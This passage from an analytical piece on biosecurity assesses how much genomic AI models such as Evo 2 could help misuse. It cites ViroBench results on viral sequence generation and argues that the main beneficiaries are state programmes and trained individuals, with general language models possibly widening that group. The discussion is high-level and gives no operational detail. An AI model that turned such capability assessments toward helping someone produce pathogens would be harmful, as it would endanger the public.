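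It is less clear how dangerous the missing ability would be. *ViroBench* (2026) tested several genomic models on viruses, and the 40-billion-weight Evo 2 scored only slightly higher than the one-billion-weight version at generating sequences. For now, making a model of this kind larger does not seem to improve that skill much, though a poor score may partly reflect the viruses missing from Evo 2's training data.

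A person without scientific training would get little from any of these models. They produce sequences and scores, with no explanation of what these mean or what to do next. The user has to know which question to ask, recognise a wrong answer, and test the result in a laboratory. A model of DNA would not have supplied the practical experience that Aum's scientists lacked.

Biology models mainly benefit people who already have the skills and equipment. For misuse, this suggests state programmes and a few trained individuals more than a typical terrorist cell. General language models could widen that group somewhat by operating the specialised software and explaining its results. Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ouagrham-Gormley about whether language models could also make up for a lack of practical laboratory skill.
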